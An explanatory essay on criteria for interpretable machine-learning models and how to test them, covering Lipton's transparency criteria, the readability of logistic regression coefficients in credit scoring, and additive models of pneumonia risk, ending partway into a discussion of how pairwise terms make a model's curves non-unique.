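# Criteria for interpretable and transparent models, and how to test them

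## What the criteria say and what a test of them would need

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. A model is a formula or procedure that turns inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, into a prediction, such as the probability that the patient will die. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions fit past data. Lenders use models to score borrowers, and courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, so researchers, and later lawmakers, have wanted some assurance that a person can follow what a model does.

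Nobody has settled what that assurance would consist of. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) traces the complaint to 1994, when Kodratoff called the concept ill-defined and asked researchers and industry to "find objective definitions of what comprehensibility is". According to the paper, not much had changed by 2018.

### Transparent models and their formulas

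*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sorts the field's methods into two families, transparency and post-hoc explanation. A transparent model is one whose workings a person can follow without a second method to explain them, so the criteria for transparency concern the model itself. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels of an image that would most change the output if altered. Post-hoc explanations apply to any model, however large, but they can be plausible and wrong.

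The models that most often carry the label come from statistics, and the simplest is the linear model:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the inputs, w₁ to wₚ are their weights and w₀ is a constant. A generalised linear model (GLM) passes the same weighted sum through a fixed function h:

f(x) = h(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ)

Logistic regression is the GLM with h(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the output can serve as a probability. A generalised additive model (GAM) swaps each product of weight and input for a curve:

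f(x) = h(w₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ))

The curve sⱼ is the shape function of input j. Training fits its form to the data, and if every curve is straight, the GAM is a GLM. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) shows the difference on synthetic data for Covid-19 diagnosis, where logistic regression separates the sick from the healthy with a straight line and a GAM uses a curved one. In both models, a given value of an input adds the same amount to the sum whatever the other inputs are.

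*Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) lists the usual reasons for calling linear models interpretable: the structure is simple, a weight gives the mean change in the prediction when its input rises by one unit, and inputs with larger weights have more effect. The last reason is false as stated, because recording height in millimetres instead of metres shrinks its weight a thousandfold without changing any prediction. The same work also denies that linear models or GAMs are unconditionally interpretable.

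### Lipton's three criteria

Lipton identified three possible conditions for transparency. One applies to the whole model, one to its parts, and one to the procedure that trained it.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A person must be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. Lipton's example is a sparse linear model, in which most weights are zero, such as those produced by the lasso, a training method that penalises large weights. A person can work through five non-zero weights with five multiplications and a sum, but five thousand multiplications at ten seconds each would take nearly fourteen hours. Lipton notes that simulatability could refer either to the size of the model or to the work behind a single prediction. These differ for decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no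 questions. A balanced tree of 511 questions needs only nine of them for any one case. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That range leaves open whether the limit is ten weights or ten thousand.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. A tree node that picks out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150 meets this criterion. Inputs that are anonymous or heavily engineered from the raw data do not. Lipton also warns about weights that seem readable. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Either sign is easy to interpret, and a reader who sees only one of the two models can't tell that the sign is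 reversed in the other.

Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe a property of the training procedure, although later authors often use the term for the steps from input to output. For a linear model, mathematicians understand how the error varies with the weights and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. This gives some confidence in a system that retrains itself on new data. There is no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of weighted sums.

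Lipton concludes from these definitions that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A linear model with very many inputs loses simulatability, and one with heavily engineered inputs loses decomposability. A compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree. He therefore argues that linear models "are not strictly more interpretable" than deep networks, since their only clear advantage is algorithmic transparency. Heavily engineered inputs are not rare. Lipton cites his own work on clinical records, where linear models could approach a neural network's accuracy only by giving up decomposability.

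The criteria therefore apply to a particular trained model together with its inputs. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) take much the same view from a practical perspective in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They count linear regression and decision trees as interpretable, but not deep trees or regressions with hundreds of inputs and complex interaction terms.

### From criteria to checklist

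Survey authors turned the three criteria into a table with one row per class of model. The most elaborate version is in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a review of some 400 publications. Linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods, rule learners, GAMs and Bayesian models have an entry under each criterion. Tree ensembles, support vector machines and neural networks have three crosses and a note that they need post-hoc explanation.

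According to the entries, a model meets fewer of the criteria as it grows. A linear model is simulatable while its inputs are readable and interact little. It is merely decomposable once there are too many inputs to take in at once, and merely algorithmically transparent once it can only be analysed with mathematical tools. The entries give no numerical thresholds for these changes. A GAM counts as simulatable if its variables and interactions stay "within human capabilities for understanding", which restates the original question. The crosses are odd too, because training a support vector machine means solving a convex optimisation problem, in which every local minimum is a global one, so it has a fair claim to algorithmic transparency on Lipton's definition.

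Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, repeat the table in shortened form. Their entry for linear models under decomposability is "Too many interactions and predictors". Taken literally, this means a linear model would count as decomposable if it were too big. They also caution that the divide between transparent and opaque models is not binary, and that without experimental comparisons such tables give only an intuitive picture of what models can do.

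Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also claim that the levels nest. On their account a simulatable model is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well. If that were right, one test of simulatability would settle all three questions. A very small model is enough to check it:

score = 3x₁ − 2x₂, with the answer "yes" if the score is above zero

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are columns from a dataset whose owner has removed the column names. For the input (4, 5), the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ is 12 − 10 = 2, and the model answers yes. A person can calculate this in seconds, so the model is simulatable. It is not decomposable, because without the column names nobody can tell what the 3 stands for or whether it is plausible that x₁ should count in favour of a yes.

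One could defend the nesting by pointing out that the table in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues already lists readable inputs as a condition of simulatability for linear models. The nesting would then hold by definition, but watching whether people can compute the output would no longer be enough to test simulatability, because someone would also have to judge whether the inputs are readable.

A model small enough to work through by hand can also fail the third criterion. A neural network with two hidden units has few enough parameters for a person with a pocket calculator, but training it from different starting points can produce different solutions. Conversely, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl observe that a user can interpret a model's components without understanding the whole model. A regression with 400 named inputs is one example. The three criteria vary independently, so each needs its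 own test.

### A benchmark that uses the labels

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods, nine for predicting quantities and seven for classification, on 216 real-world datasets. It assigns each method one of the three labels as its "primary interpretability dimension".

| Label | Methods that carry it | What the team counted |
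|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Decision trees, optimal sparse trees, symbolic regression (a search for a compact formula) | Nodes for trees, formula size for symbolic regression |
| Decomposable | Linear, logistic, lasso and polynomial regression, GLMs, two kinds of GAM | Non-zero weights, for three of the linear methods |
| Algorithmically transparent | Nearest neighbours, naive Bayes | Nothing |

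The labels depend on the class of method, so they stay the same on every dataset, regardless of what the inputs mean or how large the trained model is. Lipton uses the lasso to illustrate simulatability and linear regression to illustrate algorithmic transparency, but both are labelled decomposable here. Symbolic regression is labelled simulatable, although its formulas may contain sines, logarithms and exponentials, which few people can work out by hand.

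To keep trees simulatable, Billa and colleagues limit their depth to six, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. The limit is consistent with that reason, since a full tree has 127 nodes at depth six and 255 at depth seven. However, they offer no evidence that people can follow a full tree of depth six but not one of depth seven.

The counts support comparisons within a family. Optimal sparse trees were markedly smaller than ordinary ones, with slightly lower accuracy and up to a hundred times the training time. The team declines to compare across families, and says in its conclusion that it did not try to quantify interpretability because there is no accepted, objective metric. The benchmark therefore measures size, which bears on simulatability, but neither of the other two criteria. This is not a failing, since the benchmark was meant to compare accuracy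 and computational demands, but it means that the three labels are descriptions the benchmark did not test.

### What a test would need

A criterion can become a binary test, which a model passes or fails, or a graded measure, which gives a number with no built-in cut-off. For example, a bank might require its credit models to have at most ten non-zero weights. This rule is precise and easy to apply, but whether it tests interpretability depends on several things it leaves out.

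It does not specify who should be able to interpret the model, and a credit analyst and a rejected applicant would set different limits. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability for this reason. They say that even logistic regression may need post-hoc help, mainly visualisation, when the audience is not expert.

Purpose matters just as much. A doctor may have only moments to understand a prediction about one patient, while a scientist looking for general patterns can spend days on the model. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it threatens particular purposes, such as ensuring that a model generalises and improving the decisions clinicians make with it. On that view, a test with no stated purpose cannot be right or wrong.

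The bank's rule uses a measurable quantity, the number of weights. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that the interpretability of linear models often comes down to sparsity, whereas many definitions of interpretability have a "know it when you see it" aspect that impedes quantitative analysis. The cut-off of ten is harder to defend, because the bank would need a reason why an eleventh weight does harm.

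Testers must also agree with one another. Two people counting a model's weights will agree if they share a convention for what counts as zero (Billa and colleagues ignore any coefficient smaller than a millionth in absolute value), but they may well disagree about whether "debt ratio, third bin" has an intuitive meaning. Scoring schemes can disagree too. Billa and colleagues report that the criteria used in an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues ranked decision trees low on interpretability, and they call this result counter-intuitive. They may be right, but rejecting the ranking for that reason means using intuition, rather than the criteria, to decide which models are interpretable.

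The last requirement is evidence that the quantity tracks understanding. The number of weights is a proxy measure, computed from the model and used in place of a direct measure of what people understand. Understanding can also depend on how results are presented. In an experiment that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite, readers estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw results as probabilities, and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies (counts such as 3 in 100). The number of weights does not capture this difference in presentation.

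Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) built their proposal in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* around this gap. They observed that researchers either show that a system is useful in some application and infer that it must be interpretable, or declare a class of models interpretable and optimise within it. Both approaches rely largely on "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim do not dismiss this appeal to intuition, because humans are the right judges of interpretability and find these notions plausible on a first check. But intuition is not enough to determine whether all models in an approved class are equally interpretable, or to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that relies on few typical examples.

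They distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with the model, and the experimenter records whether they catch more errors, say. The baseline is how much explanations written by other people help.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
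- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. It scores a proxy, such as sparsity or the depth of a tree.

The third level needs by far the fewest resources, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once someone has validated the class of models or the proxy, for example in experiments with people. The bank's rule and the node and weight counts in the 2026 benchmark both belong to this level. Billa and colleagues describe those counts as bounds on the cognitive effort that understanding requires, but they ran no experiment with people that would show this.

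### Whether anyone needs the definition

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that the effort is worth making. Her paper *Against Interpretability*, as summarized in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, argues that defining an interpretable model as one people can understand doesn't explain what "understand" means. It also doesn't specify whether they should understand the prediction, the inner workings, or the justification, which are different things. The causal path through a network does not justify its prediction, just as a description of firing neurons would not give a colleague's reasons for an answer. People also want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as fairness or reliability. Krishnan thinks they should pursue those goals directly, with whatever tools work, though she does not go so far as to say that the concept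 should be abandoned.

Her first complaint is fair about the word but weaker about the criteria, because whether a person can compute an output in five minutes is a clear question, even if its importance is disputable. Lipton had made a related point in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), which faulted both champions and critics of interpretability for failing to give specific definitions. Räz's *ML interpretability* is more constructive and examines why linear models and decision trees are highly interpretable and how GAMs retain some of that interpretability.

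A more serious problem with her advice to aim at the goals themselves is that it works only where someone can state the goal completely and measure it. Doshi-Velez and Kim agree that such cases don't need interpretability. Their examples are postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, which engineers have studied and validated in use. They say interpretability is needed when the problem statement is incomplete. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to write into a formula. If people can inspect the model, they have a chance to notice what the formula left out.

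This reply has a limit, because if nobody can state a goal in full, nobody can fully check that inspection helps achieve it. An experimenter can check part of the goal, for instance whether loan officers who see the model's weights find more of the errors planted in it. Krishnan could accept that experiment, because it measures a goal rather than a property of the model. It is also application-grounded evaluation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense. The remaining disagreement is over whether simpler tests, which count weights or nodes, predict the results of such experiments.

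## Logistic regression for credit risk: can people read the coefficients?

Lenders choose logistic regression partly for its interpretability. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with it and gives interpretability as a reason, according to Lipton. The inputs are familiar, such as the average age of a person's accounts, their debt ratio and their number of late payments. The usual claim is that the model's weights, called coefficients, explain the model, so anyone who sees them can tell how each input affects the prediction.

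### From a coefficient to a probability

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). A risk of 0.25 corresponds to odds of 0.25/0.75, or one to three. In logistic regression the probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the weighted sum of the inputs. It follows that 1 − p = e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and dividing the first expression by the second leaves

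p/(1 − p) = eᶻ

So z is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. If input xⱼ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same, z rises by the coefficient wⱼ. Writing exp(z) for eᶻ, the new odds are

exp(z + wⱼ) = exp(z) × exp(wⱼ)

A one-unit increase in an input multiplies the odds by the exponential of its coefficient. This factor, the odds ratio, is the same for everyone, but the resulting change in probability varies from person to person.

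*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob. A model predicts each person's risk of a bad outcome and counts 0.5 or more as high. Alice's risk is 0.10 and Bob's is 0.25. Both learn that one input has a coefficient of 1.61 and want to know what happens if that input rises by one unit. The exponential of 1.61 is about 5, so their odds of the bad outcome will grow fivefold.

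Alice's odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111. Multiplying them by five gives 0.556, which converts back to a probability of 0.556/1.556 = 0.357. Bob's odds rise from 0.25/0.75 = 0.333 to 1.667, so his new risk is 1.667/2.667 = 0.625. Alice's risk rises by 0.257 and she stays low-risk, while Bob's rises by 0.375 and he becomes high-risk. For someone who started at a risk of 0.90, the same coefficient would add only 0.078.

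Some authors now warn readers that a logistic regression coefficient does not represent a fixed change in probability. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tests language models on financial-literacy questions and uses logistic regression to find out what makes a question hard. It reports a coefficient of 0.332 for each additional reasoning step, an odds ratio of about 1.39, and includes this warning. That ratio adds about eight percentage points to the probability of a correct answer when the success rate is 50%, but fewer than three when it is 90%.

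### Misreadings in published research

Medical researchers often report odds ratios, and many misread them as risk ratios, which are one probability divided by another. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, cite a review of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology, 26% of which made this mistake, and a later review of obesity research that found a similar rate of 23.2%.

The odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal for rare events, because 1 − p is then close to 1, but they diverge as the event becomes more common. Alice's odds grow fivefold, but her risk grows only 3.6-fold, and Bob's risk grows 2.5-fold. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* describes a trial that subsidised malaria tests, where an odds ratio of 2.7 corresponded to a risk ratio of just 1.45. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects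 Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, say that reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio can substantially overstate the effect once incidence reaches about 10%. They examined 193 trials with a yes-or-no main outcome in five leading medical journals. Of these, 24 reported an odds ratio for that outcome, and in five of the 24 it differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

Trained researchers wrote these studies and were interpreting their own results, so the difficulty isn't confined to laypeople. But the reviews examined how researchers described a ratio, so they don't show whether a reader who has the coefficients can predict what a model will do.

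### A survey of people who build models

Dervovic and colleagues tested that with a questionnaire about two small models, each with two inputs and a constant. Model B was a logistic regression. Model A was a linearised version of it, in which a coefficient gives the change in probability itself. Participants were not told what kind of model either one was. They first saw three training scenarios that showed how the outputs changed as an input changed.

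Participants then worked through six test scenarios, each of which gave the coefficients of both models, an input, the two outputs and a change to one of the inputs. For each model, they said whether the output would rise or fall, then chose the size of the change from "around" 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30, or answered that they didn't know.

In the first scenario, the changed input rises by 3.455. Its coefficient in the linearised model is 0.058, and 0.058 × 3.455 = 0.20, which is one of the options. In the logistic model the coefficient is 0.301, so the same multiplication gives 1.04, which is larger than any possible change in a probability. To answer correctly, a participant has to take the exponential of 1.04, which is 2.83, multiply the odds by it and convert the result back to a probability. The risk rises from 0.088 to about 0.214, a change of 0.126, and the closest option is 0.10.

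The survey went to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan, where the authors work. Of these, 46 replied, and the analysis covers the 36 who completed the training scenarios and answered more than 35% of the test scenarios.

| Task | Logistic model | Linearised model | Difference in success rate (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | Mostly correct | Slightly more often correct | 3 to 16 percentage points | 0.0024 |
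| Size of change | "Don't know" most often, then wrong answers, few correct | Mostly correct | 23 to 50 percentage points | 0.0000027 |

The significance test accounts for several answers coming from the same person. Its null hypothesis is that the linearised model's success rate exceeds the other by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

Participants could tell the direction from the sign of the coefficient, and the authors think many did. The signs are the same in both models, so the small gap in accuracy means that some people saw the same sign but answered correctly for one model and wrongly for the other. When asked at the end which model was easier to reason about, the largest group said neither. Thirteen people chose the linearised model and only one chose the logistic model. This preference was significant (p = 0.0009) but modest, given how many people saw no difference.

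These results are good evidence that logistic coefficients, shown without further explanation, fail to convey the size of an effect even to people who work with models. They are weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that skilled people cannot reliably reproduce what a small logistic regression does. Nobody told the participants that Model B was logistic, so they had to guess the formula before they could apply it. The questionnaire's instructions were also to rely on intuition rather than spend much time calculating, although calculators were allowed. A loan officer who had the formula and five minutes to apply it might do much better.

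The answer options may also have widened the gap. In the first scenario, the linearised model's change matches an option exactly, while the logistic model's change falls between two. The questionnaire's introduction mentioned that a mathematical transformation related the two models. Anyone who therefore reused the linearised model's answer would have wrongly chosen 0.20 for the logistic model.

The participants were a small group of volunteers from one firm. The model had only two inputs, far fewer than a credit model has, and they were named X₁ and X₂, so participants could not use any knowledge of lending to check their answers. Earlier experiments had varied the number of inputs, but they used linear models that predict quantities, which do not require converting from odds.

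### Straightening the curve

The paper also proposes the linearised model as a remedy, under the name "linearised additive model". It works for GAMs as well as for logistic regression. It replaces the S-shaped logistic curve with three straight pieces: a flat one at 0, a sloping one, and a flat one at 1.

The slope runs from z = −α to z = α, and α is chosen so that the squared gap between the two curves, added up over all values of z, is as small as possible. The outer pieces have to lie flat at 0 and 1, because otherwise the total error would be infinite. The logistic curve is symmetric about z = 0, so the slope must be centred there. That leaves only α, and a numerical search puts the minimum at about 2.5996. The model becomes

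risk = 1/2 + (w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ)/(2α), cut off at 0 and 1

Since 2α is about 5.2, a lender can convert a trained logistic regression without retraining it, by dividing every coefficient by 5.2 and adding 0.5 to the total score. The coefficient of 1.61 becomes 0.310, so a one-unit rise in that input adds 31 percentage points to anyone's predicted risk, provided the result stays between 0 and 1.

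Dervovic and colleagues add 0.310 to Alice's and Bob's original risks and get 0.41 and 0.56. But 0.10 and 0.25 are the logistic model's outputs, and the linearised model starts from slightly different ones. Alice's log-odds are −2.197, which gives 1/2 − 2.197/5.2 = 0.077. Applying the definition throughout gives these results:

| | Logistic: before | After | Change | Linearised: before | After | Change |
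|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.100 | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.077 | 0.387 | 0.310 |
| Bob | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.289 | 0.598 | 0.310 |

Alice is still low-risk and Bob high-risk. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two models always classify people the same way, because both curves pass through 0.5 at z = 0.

The two models also rank people in the same order, except that the linearised one creates ties at 0 and 1. The shared order explains why the linearised model loses so little accuracy, measured here by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. On 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets (13 of them slices of one lender's records), linearising lowered AUC by 0.000 for plain logistic regression and 0.003 for two kinds of additive model. The 0.000 partly reflects seven slices on which plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, and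 so had no accuracy to lose. The loss was still small where plain logistic regression worked well. On Australian credit data, for instance, AUC fell from 0.926 to 0.923.

Calibration worsens more. A model is well calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% default. The average gap between predicted and actual rates grew by around 0.005, and the largest gap by around 0.03. The main reason is probably the flat pieces, which turn every risk below 7% into 0 and every risk above 93% into 1. On the lender's records, about 80% of the linearised additive models' predictions were exactly 0 or 1. A lender who charges more for a 5% risk than for a 1% risk could not use them. The paper suggests a larger α for such cases, although this worsens the fit.

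The flat pieces also limit where a coefficient can be read as a fixed change in probability. In AIhub's *Building trust in AI* (2024), Dervovic describes a linearised model that predicts whether a house will sell for more than $300,000. Each extra square foot adds 0.002 to the probability, but only between 1,500 and 2,000 square feet. Enlarging a house from 1,450 to 1,550 square feet therefore adds 0.1 rather than 0.2, because only 50 of the 100 extra square feet fall within that range.

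### A coefficient depends on the other inputs

Linearising does nothing about the reversal of sign in Lipton's flu example. Suppose a town of 2,000 people has a bad flu season, with these invented figures:

| | Unvaccinated | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 160 of 800 ill (20%) | 20 of 200 ill (10%) |
| 65 and over | 120 of 200 ill (60%) | 320 of 800 ill (40%) |
| Everyone | 280 of 1,000 ill (28%) | 340 of 1,000 ill (34%) |

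A logistic regression with vaccination as its only input reproduces the bottom row. The odds of illness are 0.34/0.66 = 0.515 for the vaccinated and 0.28/0.72 = 0.389 for the unvaccinated. The odds ratio is 1.32, and the coefficient is its logarithm, +0.28. If the model also has an input for being 65 or over, the vaccination coefficient reflects the difference within each age group. In both groups, the odds for the vaccinated are 4/9 of the odds for the unvaccinated, so the coefficient is −0.81.

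Neither model contains a mistake. Vaccinated people in this town fall ill more often than unvaccinated people because most of them are old, but at any given age they fall ill less often.

Leaving out an input can shift the other coefficients even when it is unrelated to the other inputs. Suppose each age group had 500 vaccinated and 500 unvaccinated people, with the same rates of illness as before. Overall, 40% of the unvaccinated and 25% of the vaccinated would fall ill. Without age in the model, the odds ratio is 0.5 and the coefficient is −0.69, although within each age group the coefficient is still −0.81. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues repeat a warning that omitted inputs affect a model's odds ratios, which makes it unsafe to compare them across models with different variables, or across samples, groups or periods. A lender that adds one input and retrains can expect all the other coefficients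 to change. If two inputs duplicate each other, the data may not determine a single set of coefficients.

A coefficient can also correctly predict that a borrower's score will improve when their ability to repay has not changed. Lipton points out, for example, that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before.

### Which criterion fails

A credit model of this kind is transparent and simulatable, because its formula is public, its inputs have names, and a person with a calculator can work out a prediction from a handful of them. The survey results don't count against this, because the participants did not have the formula.

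Logistic regression does less well on decomposability, which requires each parameter to have an intuitive meaning. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* counts the model as interpretable even though readers must interpret its weights as log-odds. That is reasonable if a meaning only has to be exact. If people must also be able to use it, whether the model qualifies depends on what they are asked. The JPMorgan staff could mostly tell whether the risk would rise or fall, but mostly not by how much.

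A pass/fail test could measure how well people predict the size of a change in risk. A bank could show its loan officers the coefficients and an applicant's current risk, then ask for the new risk after a stated change in one input. The model passes if nine in ten officers come within five percentage points of the model's prediction for at least eight of ten applicants, drawn from across the range of risks. These thresholds are arbitrary until someone ties them to a lending decision, but two testers who used them would agree on whether the model passed.

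A cheaper test, which needs no human participants, checks whether a single number per input can describe the change in probability to within five percentage points for every possible applicant. In a logistic regression with a positive coefficient w, a unit rise has almost no effect on applicants whose probability is already close to 0 or 1. The effect is largest when the probability moves symmetrically through 0.5, where it equals tanh(w/4). Five points either way allows a spread of 0.10, so a coefficient passes if its size is below about 0.40. The coefficient of 1.61 has a spread of 0.38 and fails. Strictly speaking, its linearised counterpart fails too, because an applicant at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05. For it to pass, the tester would have to exclude applicants whose probability would go past 0 or 1. The tester must also fix the units, since a lender could otherwise pass by measuring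 debt in dollars instead of thousands of dollars.

On the flu data, this easier test passes the misleading coefficient of +0.28, which makes the vaccine look harmful, and fails the −0.81 from the model that takes age into account. To catch this error, a tester would have to retrain the model with plausible inputs added and removed, and record which coefficients change sign.

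## An additive model of pneumonia risk: when does a sum of curves explain a prediction?

A coefficient describes an input's effect on the log-odds well only if that effect is linear. GAMs remove this restriction by fitting a curve for each input. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) argued that users can still interpret such models easily because the models contain no interactions. Two inputs interact when the effect of one on the sum depends on the value of the other.

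Lou and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean that users can understand what each input contributes. Each input's contribution is shown by a curve, which may take any shape. In their model of concrete strength, strength rises almost linearly with the amount of cement, but the curves for water and age bend. A reader can see what a sample's water content contributes by finding the amount on the horizontal axis and reading the contribution off the vertical axis.

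They rate linear models at three pluses for intelligibility, additive models at two and models with unrestricted interactions at one, but they didn't ask any users. They did measure accuracy. With the average error of a GAM with smooth curves set at 1.00, linear and logistic regression had an average error of 1.45, their best GAM 0.95, and random forests, which average many decision trees, 0.84.

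That best GAM builds its curves from many small decision trees, each of which uses a single input and corrects some of the sum's remaining error. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) works this way, cycling through the inputs so that each can account for the remaining error. A neural additive model trains a separate small neural network for each input and adds up their outputs. In both cases, people read the curves and ignore the trees or networks behind them. Lipton's decomposability criterion requires every parameter to have an intuitive meaning, and the weights inside those networks have none, so only the curves can meet it.

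### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers considered them too dangerous to use because a different system, which learned rules, had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

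The rule described a true pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to admit would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. The researchers knew how to correct the networks for asthma but not what similar patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression, where they could change the asthma coefficient by hand.

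Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients, 46 inputs and a death rate of 10.86%. They trained a GAM and then added ten pairwise terms, each of which depends on two inputs at once and can be shown as a heat map. The algorithm fits the curves first, ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and keeps as many as improve predictions on held-out data. The final model had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.854 for the GAM without pairs, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

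Each term adds to the log-odds of death. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If all other terms are zero, an 86-year-old with a normal temperature has a total of −1.85, or a risk of 14%. With the fever, the total is at least −0.85, or a risk of at least 30%.

Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again, along with lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect the same cause, because these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had produced no rule about it.

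Other curves exposed peculiarities of the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the dataset had no patients in that range. Whoever compiled it had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero. The age curve jumped at 67 and again at 86. Changes in activity and health insurance at retirement might explain the first jump, but Caruana and colleagues could not rule out that overfitting or correlated inputs produced such details.

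Someone can repair the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. The repair may be incomplete, because the inputs also include wheezing and chronic lung disease. If asthmatic patients have these conditions more often than others, those curves may account for part of their misleadingly low predicted risk.

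Whether the term needs repair depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, whereas a doctor is deciding whether to give that care.

The case is good evidence that people who can inspect a model may find dangerous patterns in it, but weaker evidence that curves in particular help them do so. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its "curve" has only two points, and logistic regression showed the same pattern as a single coefficient. The heart-rate and age curves are better examples of what a coefficient would have hidden. Caruana and colleagues also describe only what they noticed themselves, and report no experiment on whether doctors would notice it.

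The pairwise terms make the model harder to read. Among patients with cancer, the youngest are at the highest risk, while among other patients risk rises with age. A reader therefore has to combine the age curve with every heat map that involves age to see the whole effect of age.

Size is another obstacle. The same team trained a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. Nobody can study that many graphs, so they sorted the terms for each patient and showed the top six for three patients. Log-odds are also as awkward on the axis of a graph as they are in a table of coefficients. One patient's top six terms were all drugs, which together added 1.54 to the log-odds. Caruana and colleagues write that these terms alone "triple the odds" of readmission, but the exponential of 1.54 is 4.7, so the odds more than quadruple.

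### One function, several sets of curves

All these readings assume that the model has only one set of curves, but without further conditions it has infinitely many. For example, adding 5 to every point of one curve and subtracting 5 from every point of another changes both graphs but no prediction. Centring each curve, so that it averages zero over the training data, rules out such shifts.

Once a model has pairwise terms, centring is not enough. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and a model whose output is their product. The product can also be written as

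x₁x₂ = 1/4 + (x₁ − 1/2)/2 + (x₂ − 1/2)/2 + (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting the rest gives x₁x₂ again. The two sides make identical predictions but lead to different graphs:

| | Constant | Effect of raising x₁ from 0 to 1 | Effect of raising x₂ from 0 to 1 | Pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | 0 | None | None | 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0 |
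| Right side | 1/4 | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/4 if the inputs are equal, −1/4 if they differ |

Someone who sees the first set of graphs would conclude that neither input matters on its own, while the second set suggests that each has a substantial effect.

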